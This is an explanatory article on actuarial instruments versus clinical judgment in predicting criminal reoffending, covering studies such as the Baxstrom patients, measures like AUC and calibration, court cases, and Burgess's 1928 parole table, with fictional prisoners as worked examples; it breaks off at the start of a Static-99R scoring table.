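# Actuarial versus clinical judgment in predicting reoffending

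## What is being predicted, and the three ways of predicting it

When a parole board decides whether to release a prisoner early, it relies largely on a forecast of whether that person, if released, will commit a given kind of offence within a given time. Judges face the same question at sentencing, and psychiatric hospitals face it before they discharge a patient with a violent history. An expert can answer it by studying the person and forming an opinion, which psychologists call clinical judgment even when the expert is not a clinician. The alternative is an actuarial method, which uses a fixed rule to turn recorded facts into a score, much as an insurer prices a policy. In about a century of comparisons, the rule has usually matched the unaided expert or done modestly better, but both make many mistakes.

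Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers for Pennsylvania's parole board saw 1,035 prisoners. The board then made 743 final decisions, 84.7% of them to release, and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. The interviewers also rated each prisoner on short scales for such things as the risk of future crime and "assaultive potential". *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that about a quarter of the parolees failed over the following year, and that no rating had a correlation above .06 with any of the outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A rule based on three facts (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year inside) reached .22, which is still weak but better than the interviewers' ratings. The comparison covers only people whom the board released, so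 it largely excludes the prisoners who worried the interviewers most, which may make the interviewers look worse than they were.

More recent research also favours risk assessment tools. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies that compared the tools directly with unstructured judgment. The studies covered 45,673 judgments of risk, and the tools were significantly more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending. The older literature deserves less trust than it usually gets. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier systematic reviews and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for expert judgment instead of testing it.

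### Three methods, one prisoner

Suppose the board has to assess Martin Hale, a fictional prisoner. Hale is 34 and has served two years of a four-year sentence for robbing a shop. He has five earlier convictions, the first at 16, and he was using heroin at the time of the robbery. Prison staff have disciplined him twice in the past year. His sister has offered him a room, and her husband has offered him a job in a garage. The board wants to know whether he will commit a violent offence within three years of release.

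In **unaided clinical judgment**, an expert predicts reoffending from an interview and the case file, without a fixed list of factors or a fixed way of combining them. A psychologist reads Hale's file, talks with him for an hour, notices what looks like real shame when he speaks of the shopkeeper, weighs that and the job offer against his record, and tells the board that the risk is fairly low. A colleague might have focused on the heroin and said the opposite. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, point out that evaluators do this in different ways, so it is not really a single method.

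An **actuarial instrument** is a fixed list of scored items, with a fixed rule for combining them into a total score that is matched to the reoffending rate of past cases with the same score. One might give two points for a first conviction before 18, two for four or more convictions, two for release before the age of 25, and one each for a violent current offence, a drug problem and a recent breach of prison rules. Hale scores 7 out of 9. According to the manual, 400 earlier prisoners scored 7 and police arrested 140 of them for a violent offence within three years, so his forecast is 35%. Anyone who scores the file correctly will get the same figure. His shame and the garage job don't affect it, because neither is on the list. Most of the items in this example are static factors, such as past convictions, which treatment cannot change. A current drug problem is a dynamic factor, which treatment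 might change. Real instruments are often longer. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which many prison and probation services use, has 54 items.

**Structured professional judgment** (SPJ), which dates from the 1990s, specifies the factors to consider but leaves the final judgment of risk to the expert. *Risk Assessment for Future Offending* (Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues, 2017), a primer for judges, describes one widely studied example, the HCR-20, whose 20 items cover a person's history, present clinical state and future circumstances. The assessor marks each item as absent, possibly present or present. Hale's assessor does this, then follows the steps set out in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* rather than relying on a total. She considers which factors matter in his case, works out how they lead to violence (he robs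 when he needs money for heroin), and draws up a plan to manage the risk with drug treatment, regular testing and the garage job. Finally, she gives a summary risk rating of low, moderate or high, which for Hale is moderate.

In practice, evaluators don't always keep to these definitions. Many score an actuarial instrument and then override its risk level with one of their own. Others reconstruct each of a person's past violent acts in detail and look for a pattern. Although both approaches were common, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon left them out of their review because hardly anyone had tested them.

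### Collecting information and combining it

An assessor first collects information about a person and then combines it into a forecast. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* set the terms of the debate, compared ways of doing the second step, so either method can use interviews or numbers. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, start from a single set of data about a person, which may include interviewers' ratings, life history and test results. The clinical method combines the data by informal reflection and sometimes discussion. The mechanical method, of which actuarial instruments are the main example, combines them by an explicit procedure that always gives the same output for the same data.

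So an interview impression can be an item in a formula. The psychologist could rate Hale's remorse from 0 to 2, and a rule could add that number to his other points. If she instead gave him a personality test with printed norms and a numerical score, but decided by intuition how much the score should count, her prediction would still be clinical. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a well-known actuarial instrument, includes items that take clinical judgment to rate. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains that the VRAG remains actuarial because the total score determines the result.

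One of the studies in Meehl's book shows why the distinction matters. Pollock reproduces the passage in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Skilled readers of case records rated particular features of people's first interviews, and a crude formula combined the ratings. The result correlated .62 with a later measure of how far each case had progressed, and .52 in 47 fresh cases not used to build the formula. The same readers also made direct predictions from the same interviews, but these were worthless, and the readers did not agree with one another. They could evidently extract useful information from the interviews but could not combine it. The study was small and its outcome was not crime, but it separates these two steps more cleanly than most comparisons do.

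In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer classified forecasts by whether people collected the information by judgment or by a mechanical procedure such as a test, and whether they combined it by judgment or by rule. Either way of collecting information can be paired with either way of combining it. Sawyer used the term "clinical synthesis" for cases in which an expert takes a rule's output into account when making their own judgment.

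*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in the courts, makes the same separation in notation. X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. An instrument's forecast is f(X). A judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for informative things that nobody recorded, such as an expression of remorse, and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The judge and the instrument can therefore differ both in what goes into the forecast and in the function that processes it. If a judge beats an instrument, the reason may be U, and the missing fact could then be recorded and added to the formula. Testing g against f requires giving the judge and the instrument the same information.

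Hanson and Morton-Bourgon adapted Sawyer's scheme for their review of 79 studies of men who had committed sexual offences. They kept the question about combination but replaced the question about collection. They asked instead whether the items were chosen because they had predicted reoffending in earlier data ("empirical") or based on a theory of offending ("conceptual").

| Type of assessment | Choice of items | Final judgment | Examples |
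|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical actuarial | Past data | Fixed rule | VRAG; Static-99, for sexual offending |
| Conceptual actuarial | Theory | Fixed rule | Vermont's Sex Offender Treatment Needs and Progress Scale; the summed items of the SVR-20 |
| Structured professional judgment | Theory | Expert | SVR-20 (Sexual Violence Risk-20) |
| Unstructured judgment | Varies by case, or unknown | Expert | None |

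The SVR-20 can be used in two of the three ways. An assessor who rates its twenty items and then considers the ratings to reach a judgment about risk is using structured professional judgment (SPJ). If a researcher adds up the same ratings instead, the total is an actuarial score. Researchers often do this, so a published result for an SPJ instrument may involve no professional judgment.

There are two actuarial rows because evaluators disagree about what an assessment is for. Some want only the most accurate forecast and will accept any item that improves it. Others want to understand why a person offends so that they can do something about it, and an item such as age at first offence does little to help them. The two kinds of actuarial measure were almost equally accurate at predicting sexual reoffending, which suggests that choosing items that help explain why someone offends loses little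 accuracy.

### What counts as reoffending

The US National Institute of Justice defines recidivism as a relapse into criminal behaviour, often after a sanction. In practice, as the National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) notes, researchers count acts that lead to arrest, conviction or imprisonment within a set period, typically three years from release. The choice of event and period changes the answer a great deal. The National Academies give these figures for people who left prison in 34 American states in 2012 after serving a year or more (the conviction figures cover 31 of the states):

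| Event | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 36.8% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| New conviction | 22.9% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| Return to prison | 19.9% | 38.6% | 45.8% |

The type of offence matters as much. Within five years police had arrested 70.8% of the group, but only 28.3% of the group for a violent offence. The first figure includes arrests for breaking the conditions of release, which may involve no danger to anyone.

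Each of these measures depends on what officials did as well as what the released person did. Many crimes never reach the police, and the police do not solve all of those that do. Someone who lives in an area with more officers is more likely to appear in the statistics than someone who commits the same offence but lives where there are fewer. Police also arrest some people who have done nothing. Return to prison is especially hard to interpret because parolees can be sent back for a "technical violation", such as a missed appointment or a failed drug test. Yet a technical violation can conceal a real offence. Of more than 265,000 technical violations in California in 2003–04, about 65% involved alleged breaches of the criminal code. Researchers could instead ask people what they have done, but such surveys are expensive, people forget or conceal things, and few recent studies of released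 prisoners use them.

The Pennsylvania study counted absconding and technical violations as "failure" along with new crimes, so its three-fact rule was partly predicting breaches of parole conditions. A parole board that wants to predict violence would need a different test.

### Base rate, AUC and calibration

The **base rate** is the share of a whole group that reoffends within the follow-up period. In the 2012 group, the five-year base rate was about 71% for any arrest and 28% for an arrest for violence. Someone who knew only that Hale belonged to that group should put his five-year chance of an arrest for violence at 28%. Further facts about him are useful to the extent that they justify changing that estimate. Rates also depend on how researchers select the group. In 17 states, 46% of the people released in a given year were back in prison within five years, but the figure was 27% when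 researchers sampled from everyone who had been in prison over a longer period. The rates differ because high-risk people are overrepresented among a single year's releases. Sexual reoffending is much rarer. Across the studies that Hanson and Morton-Bourgon collected, the recorded rate was 12.4% over an average of five to six years, which they regard as an underestimate because some offences go undetected.

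Low base rates make the percentage of correct forecasts a poor measure of skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a group in which fewer than 5% reoffend. A model that always predicts "no" for this group will be right more than 95% of the time but will never identify a reoffender.

Researchers therefore tend to report the **AUC** (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender was rated riskier than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 8 and 4, and three who did not had scores of 6, 3 and 2. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in all but one (4 against 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Real instruments do less well. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values from 0.64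 to 0.73 for six tools that American courts use before trial.

AUC also shows how large the "modest margin" is. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon express accuracy as *d*, the gap between the average scores of reoffenders and others, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. For sexual reoffending, the average *d* was .70 for empirical actuarial measures designed for that outcome and .43 for unstructured judgment, though the second average comes from only nine findings. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, those values correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.69 and 0.62, which means the instrument would put about 69 out of 100 pairs in the right order and the expert about 62.

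An instrument can rank people well and still give inaccurate probabilities. **Calibration** is how closely forecast probabilities match the rates later observed. Hale's forecast of 35% is well calibrated if police later arrest about 35 of every 100 released prisoners with his score. Suppose another state adopts the instrument, but police there arrest only 20 of every 100 such people, because violence is rarer or fewer victims report it. The forecast would then be much too high for people with that score. The AUC might not change, since it depends only on how well the instrument ranks people.

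Very few validation studies report calibration, and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon also measured only ranking. Calibration is harder to measure for structured professional judgment (SPJ). When Hanson and Morton-Bourgon wrote, the developers of SPJ guidelines had not tried to attach probabilities to "low", "moderate" and "high", so a board that received Hale's "moderate" rating would have had no figure to compare with the actual reoffending rate of people like him.

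## Judging risk by interview and experience

An unaided assessment usually begins with written records. Martin Hale's psychologist reads the police account of the robbery, his criminal record, the prison's disciplinary reports and any earlier assessments of him. Then she interviews him. When someone has a history of violence, a careful interviewer asks about each incident in turn, covering the details that Heilbrun and colleagues list, such as what the person was thinking and feeling, who else was there, how he chose the victim, and whether drugs or a weapon played a part. After an hour or so, she has an impression of Hale. If the prison holds case conferences, she presents it to colleagues, perhaps a psychiatrist, a social worker and an officer from his wing. They add what they have seen of him, and the group reaches a view through discussion. She then writes an opinion for the parole board,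 without ever having to say how much weight she gave to each piece of information.

Clinicians make many such judgments without writing a formal report. The *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* describes much of this work as invisible because it is routine. When an expert writes to a court, the court tends to follow the expert's opinion. Henry Steadman reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) that New York judges agreed with psychiatrists about 90% of the time when deciding whether defendants were fit to stand trial.

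### What an interview can reveal

The best argument for interviewing people is that some of the most important facts about them are not on file. Monahan (1981), in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, a guide for mental health professionals, gives the invented case of Mr Smith, aged 20. According to the police, he was drunk or high when he threatened his supervisor, Mr Brown, with a crowbar, and he had two earlier arrests for assault. In the interview Smith volunteers that he is still enraged, has thought about nothing else in hospital, and would love five minutes alone with Brown. He explains that both earlier assaults came after he had drunk heavily and someone had humiliated him in front of his friends. He also says that he doesn't want to go to jail and is sorry he threatened his co-workers. The examiner now knows of an intended victim, a pattern in the violence and some reasons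 for restraint.

In the case behind the *Tarasoff* lawsuit of the 1970s, a man told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman who had rejected him. He harmed nobody during the two months she was away, but murdered her shortly after she came home. His criminal record could not have shown who was in danger, or when. An interview can also reveal a change that lowers the risk. If a man has only ever attacked his wife, and she has since divorced him and moved to another city, his past assaults are a poor predictor of future violence.

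The guide recommends asking about weapons, especially recent purchases, and checking what the person says with police, hospitals and relatives. It concedes that statistical methods have advantages but argues that a clinician may do better with rare events that nobody anticipated when building a formula, and in emergencies for which no statistics exist. These are all examples of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call U, the informative facts that an instrument does not record. They are good reasons to hold an interview, but they don't show that the interviewer can use what she hears to predict accurately. To test that, researchers need to know what happened to people whom experts considered dangerous, and until the 1960s the authorities rarely released such people.

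### The Baxstrom patients

The first large test came about by accident, through a lawsuit. In 1958 police in Rochester, New York, arrested Johnnie Baxstrom for assault, and a court sent him to prison for up to three years. The state later moved him to Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill convicts, and kept him there after his sentence ended because its psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by giving him neither a jury trial nor a proper review of whether he was dangerous. New York then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to 18 civil hospitals. Staff there expected violence, and Monahan's earlier review of the research, *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, mentions secure wards and judo lessons among their preparations.

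Steadman, who worked for the state's mental health department, traced the patients over the next four years with Joseph Cocozza and other colleagues. By October 1970 half were still in civil hospitals, a third were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 26 of the 967 had ever gone back to a hospital for the criminally insane. The researchers then studied a sample of 246 more closely and found that 20% had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. Hospitals had released 121 of the sample. Police arrested 21 of them over an average of two and a half years, and courts convicted nine, only one for a violent act by Monahan's count.

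The psychiatrists had overestimated the danger. Still, the episode is an imperfect test of expert forecasting, because the researchers inferred the forecasts from the fact that the state had not transferred these patients earlier. The patients were also unusual. On average they were 47 years old and had spent 14 continuous years in hospitals for the criminally insane, and Steadman warned that they were not typical of the younger people then entering such hospitals.

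In the two years before the ruling, the psychiatrists had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same hospitals. Of these patients, 6% later had a record of assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. Police rearrested 12% of those released, compared with 17% of the released Baxstrom patients. The approved patients were about ten years older, which may account for the whole difference. But judging by these figures, the psychiatrists ranked the two groups correctly by risk and badly overestimated the risk in the group they held back.

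The researchers could not predict dangerousness much better themselves. They built a Legal Dangerousness Scale that scored each patient from 0 to 15 on his juvenile record, earlier imprisonment or arrests, violent convictions and latest offence. The 26 patients who went back to the secure hospitals averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men, yet more than 90% of patients who scored 9 or above never went back. Taking age into account helped, but for every patient under 50 with a score of at least 5 who proved dangerous, at least two did not. Predicting that none of them would be dangerous would have produced the fewest errors.

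### Right one time in three

By the late 1970s, Monahan could tabulate eight studies that checked predictions of violence, some made by clinicians and some by statistical methods. In every study, most of the people labelled dangerous committed no recorded dangerous act; the share ranged from 54% to more than 99%.

For one of these studies, Harry Kozol and colleagues spent ten years studying almost 600 offenders. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each one independently, and the team added a full set of psychological tests and a complete case history. Few unaided assessments can have been more thorough. Over a five-year follow-up, 34.7% of those the team had called dangerous committed a serious assault, compared with 8% of the rest.

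The experts did worse in another of the eight studies. A New York law of 1971 required two psychiatrists to report whether a defendant who was unfit for trial was dangerous, which it defined, in effect, as being a danger to others. Cocozza and Steadman followed a group of these defendants for three years. Police rearrested 14% of those the psychiatrists had judged dangerous and 16% of the others for a violent offence.

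Monahan summed up this literature in his 1981 monograph, writing that psychiatrists and psychologists were accurate in "no more than one out of three predictions of violent behavior". Courts and researchers have quoted the sentence ever since. He meant predictions covering several years, about people in institutions who had a diagnosis of mental illness and had already been violent. These qualifications were soon dropped, and in 1993 the Supreme Court wrote that psychiatric predictions of violence by mentally ill people are inaccurate.

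Mossman (2000) argued in *Assessing the Risk of Violence* that the one-in-three figure had misled nearly everybody. He gave the example of an airport metal detector that catches 99.9% of armed passengers and stays silent for 90% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in a thousand carries a weapon, about 99% of the alarms will be false because unarmed passengers are so numerous, even though the detector works well. The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, so it is a poor measure of how well a person or a machine can tell two groups apart.

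Only 11% of the 435 people in Kozol's follow-up were violent. The clinicians labelled 49 people dangerous, and about 17 of them, or one in three, were violent. They labelled 386 safe, and about 31 of them were violent. The people labelled dangerous were therefore more than four times as likely to commit a serious assault as those labelled safe. But the clinicians had passed as safe about 31 of the 48 people who went on to be violent, which the one-in-three figure does not show.

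Mossman estimated an AUC for each of the four studies in the monograph that gave enough data, obtaining 0.48, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.82, an average of 0.67. He also found that long-term forecasts were about as accurate as short-term ones, averaging 0.69 for forecasts covering a few days and 0.72 for those covering one to six months. The long-term figures should be treated with some caution because each study supplied only a yes or a no about each person, so Mossman had to assume the shape of the rest of the curve. The 0.82 comes from Patuxent, a Maryland institution where 7% of patients whom the staff recommended for release reoffended, compared with 39% to 46% of those whom courts released over staff objections. But the first group continued treatment as outpatients while on parole, which may explain some of the staff's apparent accuracy.

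Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of violence. Monahan describes one attempt to predict assaultive behaviour in which 16% of the positive predictions were correct when the outcome was homicide, assault, attempted murder, battery or rape. When the researchers also counted robbery, all sexual offences, weapon offences and disturbing the peace, 53% of the same predictions were correct.

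### Expert forecasts in court

The early findings reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of capital murder. At a separate sentencing hearing, the same jurors had to decide whether he would probably commit more violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. The state called two psychiatrists, who gave their opinions in answer to hypothetical questions. Barefoot argued that psychiatrists were not competent to make such predictions. The American Psychiatric Association supported him and asked the Court to exclude psychiatric testimony about long-term dangerousness.

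The Court refused to exclude the testimony. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) quote its reasoning in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. The Court said it made little sense to hold that psychiatrists, of all the people who might have an opinion, knew too little to testify, and that excluding them would be like asking it to "disinvent the wheel". It held that juries could hear the evidence and decide what it was worth. Justice Blackmun, one of three dissenters, replied that on Monahan's figures the testimony was wrong two times out of three. The majority's argument shows at most that psychiatrists are no worse than other people at making these predictions. It gives jurors no reason to trust a psychiatrist's forecast more than their own, though they may well do so when the witness is a doctor.

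Ten years later, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) published a better study, *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, which recruited patients in the emergency department of a city psychiatric hospital. They matched 357 patients whom clinicians had assessed as likely to be violent with comparison patients of the same age, race, sex and admission status, so that clinicians would not get credit for simply knowing that young men are more violent than older women. For six months the researchers interviewed the patients and people who knew them well, and searched official records. They counted any incident in which a patient laid hands on someone or threatened someone with a weapon.

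Of the patients whom clinicians had expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of the others. If the groups were of equal size, the clinicians had flagged about 60% of the patients who became violent and about 42% of those who did not. That is slightly better than chance overall, but for women the predictions were no better than chance. The clinicians were right about more than half of the patients they flagged, but much of the improvement since 1981 came from the way the researchers measured violence. They asked patients and their acquaintances, and found violence in about 45% of cases overall, a far higher base rate than in studies that relied on arrests. In *Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses*, a later analysis of emergency patients followed for six months, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues found that a statistical rule produced fewer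 false positives and fewer false negatives than clinicians did.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court changed the law on expert evidence by telling federal judges to consider whether anyone had tested a method, whether it had passed peer review, how often it was wrong, what standards controlled it and whether scientists accepted it. In *Flores v. Johnson* (2000), the appeals judge Emilio Garza wrote that psychiatric predictions of a murderer's future dangerousness failed on all five counts. He wrote this in a separate opinion, and the court decided the case on other grounds.

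Courts continued to hear such testimony. In the case that became *Coble v. Texas* (2011), the psychiatrist Dr Coons told a jury that the defendant was at high risk of reoffending. Coons relied solely on unstructured judgment and had not met the defendant for 18 years. Texas's highest criminal court held that the trial judge should not have admitted Coons's opinion, but it ruled the mistake harmless and left the death sentence in place. The American Psychological Association, a different body from the one that had intervened for Barefoot, urged the Supreme Court to take the case. Viljoen and colleagues note that its brief no longer opposed forecasting as such. It recommended structured tools, claiming only a "modest advantage" for them. The Court declined to hear the appeal.

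### Why experience teaches so little

People learn from experience only if they find out when they were wrong, and Viljoen and colleagues observe that practising clinicians seldom do. A psychologist who has assessed a thousand prisoners may therefore be little better at it than a beginner. Suppose an assessor sees 100 prisoners and calls 40 of them dangerous. The parole board keeps those 40 in prison and releases the other 60, ten of whom commit a violent offence. She may hear about some of the ten, perhaps years later and from a newspaper. She will never learn how many of the 40 would have committed no violent offence if released. She can discover only the mistakes she made by being too lenient, so she concludes that she should be stricter.

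A clinician also has incentives to overestimate danger. Monahan points out that a released patient who attacks someone brings bad publicity, while the forecaster faces almost no consequences when a harmless person stays locked up. Clinicians may also exaggerate the danger to help a patient, if a finding of dangerousness is the only legal way to get that person into treatment.

Striking details, such as a threat or a bizarre delusion, are another source of error because they hold the attention more than a base rate does. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* quotes advice from the psychologist Saleem Shah that if 10% of a group will be violent, and the specific evidence about a person is unreliable, the forecast for that person should stay very close to 10%. A clinician who has just heard someone describe wanting to harm another person may find that hard. Clinicians can also hold unsupported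 beliefs about what predicts violence. The same guide reports that mental illness was not related to violence among people with no history of violence, although clinicians commonly took it as a warning sign.

Assessors also don't share a standard. In one 1976 study, psychiatrists and psychologists who scored higher on a test of dogmatism were more likely to predict dangerousness in the same sample of cases. Assessors may also mean different things by "dangerous". In the 1960 case *Overholser v. Russell*, writing bad cheques counted as dangerous behaviour that justified keeping a man in hospital.

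A long interview gives the assessor more information, but that doesn't always make predictions more accurate. In 1966 Bartlett and Green asked psychologists to predict students' grades, either from four facts, such as their rank at high school, or from the same four and 18 more. With all 22 facts, the psychologists were more confident but less accurate. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, asked students to predict other students' grade averages from background information that included earlier grades, and in some cases from an interview as well. Some of the interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently from the random answers as from real ones, and their predictions were worse with an interview than without. In a further study, people said they would rather have a random interview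 than none.

Both experiments were about predicting grades, and students conducted the interviews in the second. Past grades predict future grades much better than anything known about a prisoner predicts violence, so an interview could do more harm to these predictions than to predictions of violence. Nobody in these studies was likely to disclose anything as useful as a plan to kill a particular person. The experiments do undermine one common defence of the interview, that the assessor came away feeling she understood the person, because people can get that feeling from nonsense.

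### Which side is paying

In court, the expert often works for one of the parties. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from identical case files, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the difference cannot have come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts, as it might in real cases.

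The participants were scoring instruments rather than giving free opinions. The gap was wider on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judgments about things like remorse, than on the Static-99R, a later version of the Static-99 based mostly on facts about age and criminal record. Unaided judgment leaves even more room for allegiance, although the experiment did not measure unaided judgment.

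### Remorse and good behaviour

The person being interviewed also has an interest in the result. Hale knows that the board wants to see remorse, so he has every reason to show it whether or not he feels it. This affects the accuracy of the board's prediction, because a show of remorse is informative only if it is more common among people who will not reoffend than among those who will.

Hale's actuarial forecast is 35%. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of prisoners who will not reoffend violently seem remorseful in an interview, as do 40% of those who will. Seeing remorse should then lower his forecast to about 21%. If those who will reoffend learn to fake remorse, so that 70% of them seem remorseful, the forecast should fall only to 32%. An assessor who cannot know which case applies cannot tell how much to trust her impression.

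Researchers have looked for this problem among people with psychopathic traits, which include superficial charm, manipulativeness and a lack of remorse. Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prison. The 90 men with high psychopathy scores were about two and a half times as likely as the others to win conditional release, despite having longer criminal records. This fits the idea that they were good at impressing the people who decided, but the researchers did not observe the hearings, so the result does not establish that deception was the cause.

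A still more alarming finding did not hold up in a longer follow-up. Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Behavior, and Sex Offender Recidivism*, studied more than 200 men who had been through a Canadian prison treatment programme. Those with relatively high psychopathy scores who behaved well in treatment were the most likely to commit a serious new offence. Many clinicians concluded that such men were learning to fool their therapists, or even that treatment made them worse. In 2005 Barbaree reported on the same men after a longer follow-up with more complete criminal records. Psychopathy still predicted serious reoffending, but behaviour in treatment did not, alone or in combination with psychopathy, so a therapist's good report gave a parole board no basis for judging these men's risk.

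## Building and scoring an actuarial instrument

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published one of the first actuarial instruments for parole. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace it to a scandal. In 1926 Illinois prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for money and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of outside experts, including Burgess, who was not a statistician and sat in on a colleague's class to brush up on statistics. Illinois used his instrument for decades.

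The method has changed little since then. A researcher collects the records of people who have left prison, identifies the facts that distinguish those who reoffended from those who did not, and assigns points to each fact. The researcher then tabulates the reoffending rate for each score, tests the table on people whose records were not used to build it, and updates it as rates change.

### Burgess's table

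Burgess took the records of men whom Illinois had already paroled and sorted them by 21 facts, including type of offence and nationality. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, a history of the method, explains the scoring. A man earned one point for each fact that put him in a category with a lower violation rate than the whole group. If 28% of all the men broke parole, for instance, but only 20% of those with a steady job before prison did, then a steady job was worth a point. Burgess added up each man's points and worked out how many men at each level had broken parole:

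| Points | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

One of the 68 men in the top group broke parole, compared with 19 of the 25 in the bottom group. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, writes that this one man committed another crime, but the table records parole violations and lists his as minor. The bottom group's rate is also uncertain, because with only 25 men the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 89%.

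Writers disagree about how many men Burgess studied and how many psychiatrists made forecasts for comparison. Recht gives 1,000 men and two prison psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl give 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, and call the figure of 1,000 a slip. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, labels Burgess's famous table as covering 1,000 cases from Joliet. Burgess drew his men equally from three Illinois prisons, so he evidently studied 3,000, and the table describes a third of them. The number of psychiatrists remains unsettled.

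### Testing the table and keeping it current

The Joliet figures work out to an AUC of about 0.79, which is better than most modern instruments achieve. But Burgess scored the same men whose outcomes he had used to decide which categories earned a point, which allows **overfitting**. Suppose twelve of the men had been sailors and, by luck, only one broke parole. Being a sailor would then earn a point, and that point would make the table look more accurate for those twelve men without helping to predict whether other sailors would break parole.

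Grove and Meehl consider the problem negligible here because the sample was large and, in their account, experts had decided in advance which factors were favourable. Schuessler says that this classification was based on the violation rates. The original table supports him, since its heading refers to factors "above the average". The large sample reduces the problem, but chance probably still accounts for some of the 0.79.

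The remedy is to test the table on people who weren't used to build it. Vold randomly split 1,192 Minnesota parolees into two groups, 597 for building a table and 595 for checking it. Men with the same score had somewhat different violation rates in the two groups, by chance. But a random split can't show whether a table will keep working in later years, because both groups come from the same period. In the 1930s, Barkev Sanders ran a harder test, using men released later. He built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, and their violation rates rose steadily from the best scores to the worst. When he applied it to 2,838 men paroled in the following six months, violation rates varied erratically with score.

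Even a table that ranks people correctly will become inaccurate if reoffending becomes more or less common. Illinois drew up a new table in 1938 from men paroled between 1925 and 1935. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that violation rates had fallen at every score, by about 13 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin later found the same problem in a study of 8,013 parolees. He noticed that a constant share of the men who broke parole within five years did so in the first year, so he could update the table annually without waiting five years for results. For example, if that share had always been 40 percent, and 10 of every 100 men with a given score broke parole in the first year, he would forecast 25 over five years.

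A parole board also wants to know how many mistakes a table would prevent. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared the errors made using a table with those made by giving everyone the same forecast. At Joliet, 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so predicting success for everyone would produce 285 errors. Predicting failure only for men with six points or fewer would produce 243, or 15% fewer. Ohlin and Duncan found an average reduction of 16% across 22 published tables. The gains are small because most men have middling scores, at which success is still more likely than failure. A table can still help a board decide which men to supervise closely, since that decision doesn't require anyone's chance of failure to exceed 50%.

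### Scoring a man on the Static-99R

The Static-99R is a modern instrument of the same kind, for adult men who have committed a sexual offence, so it doesn't apply to Martin Hale, who robbed a shop. According to *Static-99R Coding Rules* (Phenix, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017), Karl Hanson in Canada and David Thornton in England had each developed a short list of items, and they merged the two lists in 1999 to make the original Static-99.

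Colin Marsh, another fictional prisoner, is about to finish a sentence for sexually assaulting a woman he had never met. He is 42 and has never lived with a partner. He received three earlier sentences, for theft at 22, assault in a pub at 27 and indecent exposure at 35.

| Item | Marsh | Points |
|---|---|---|
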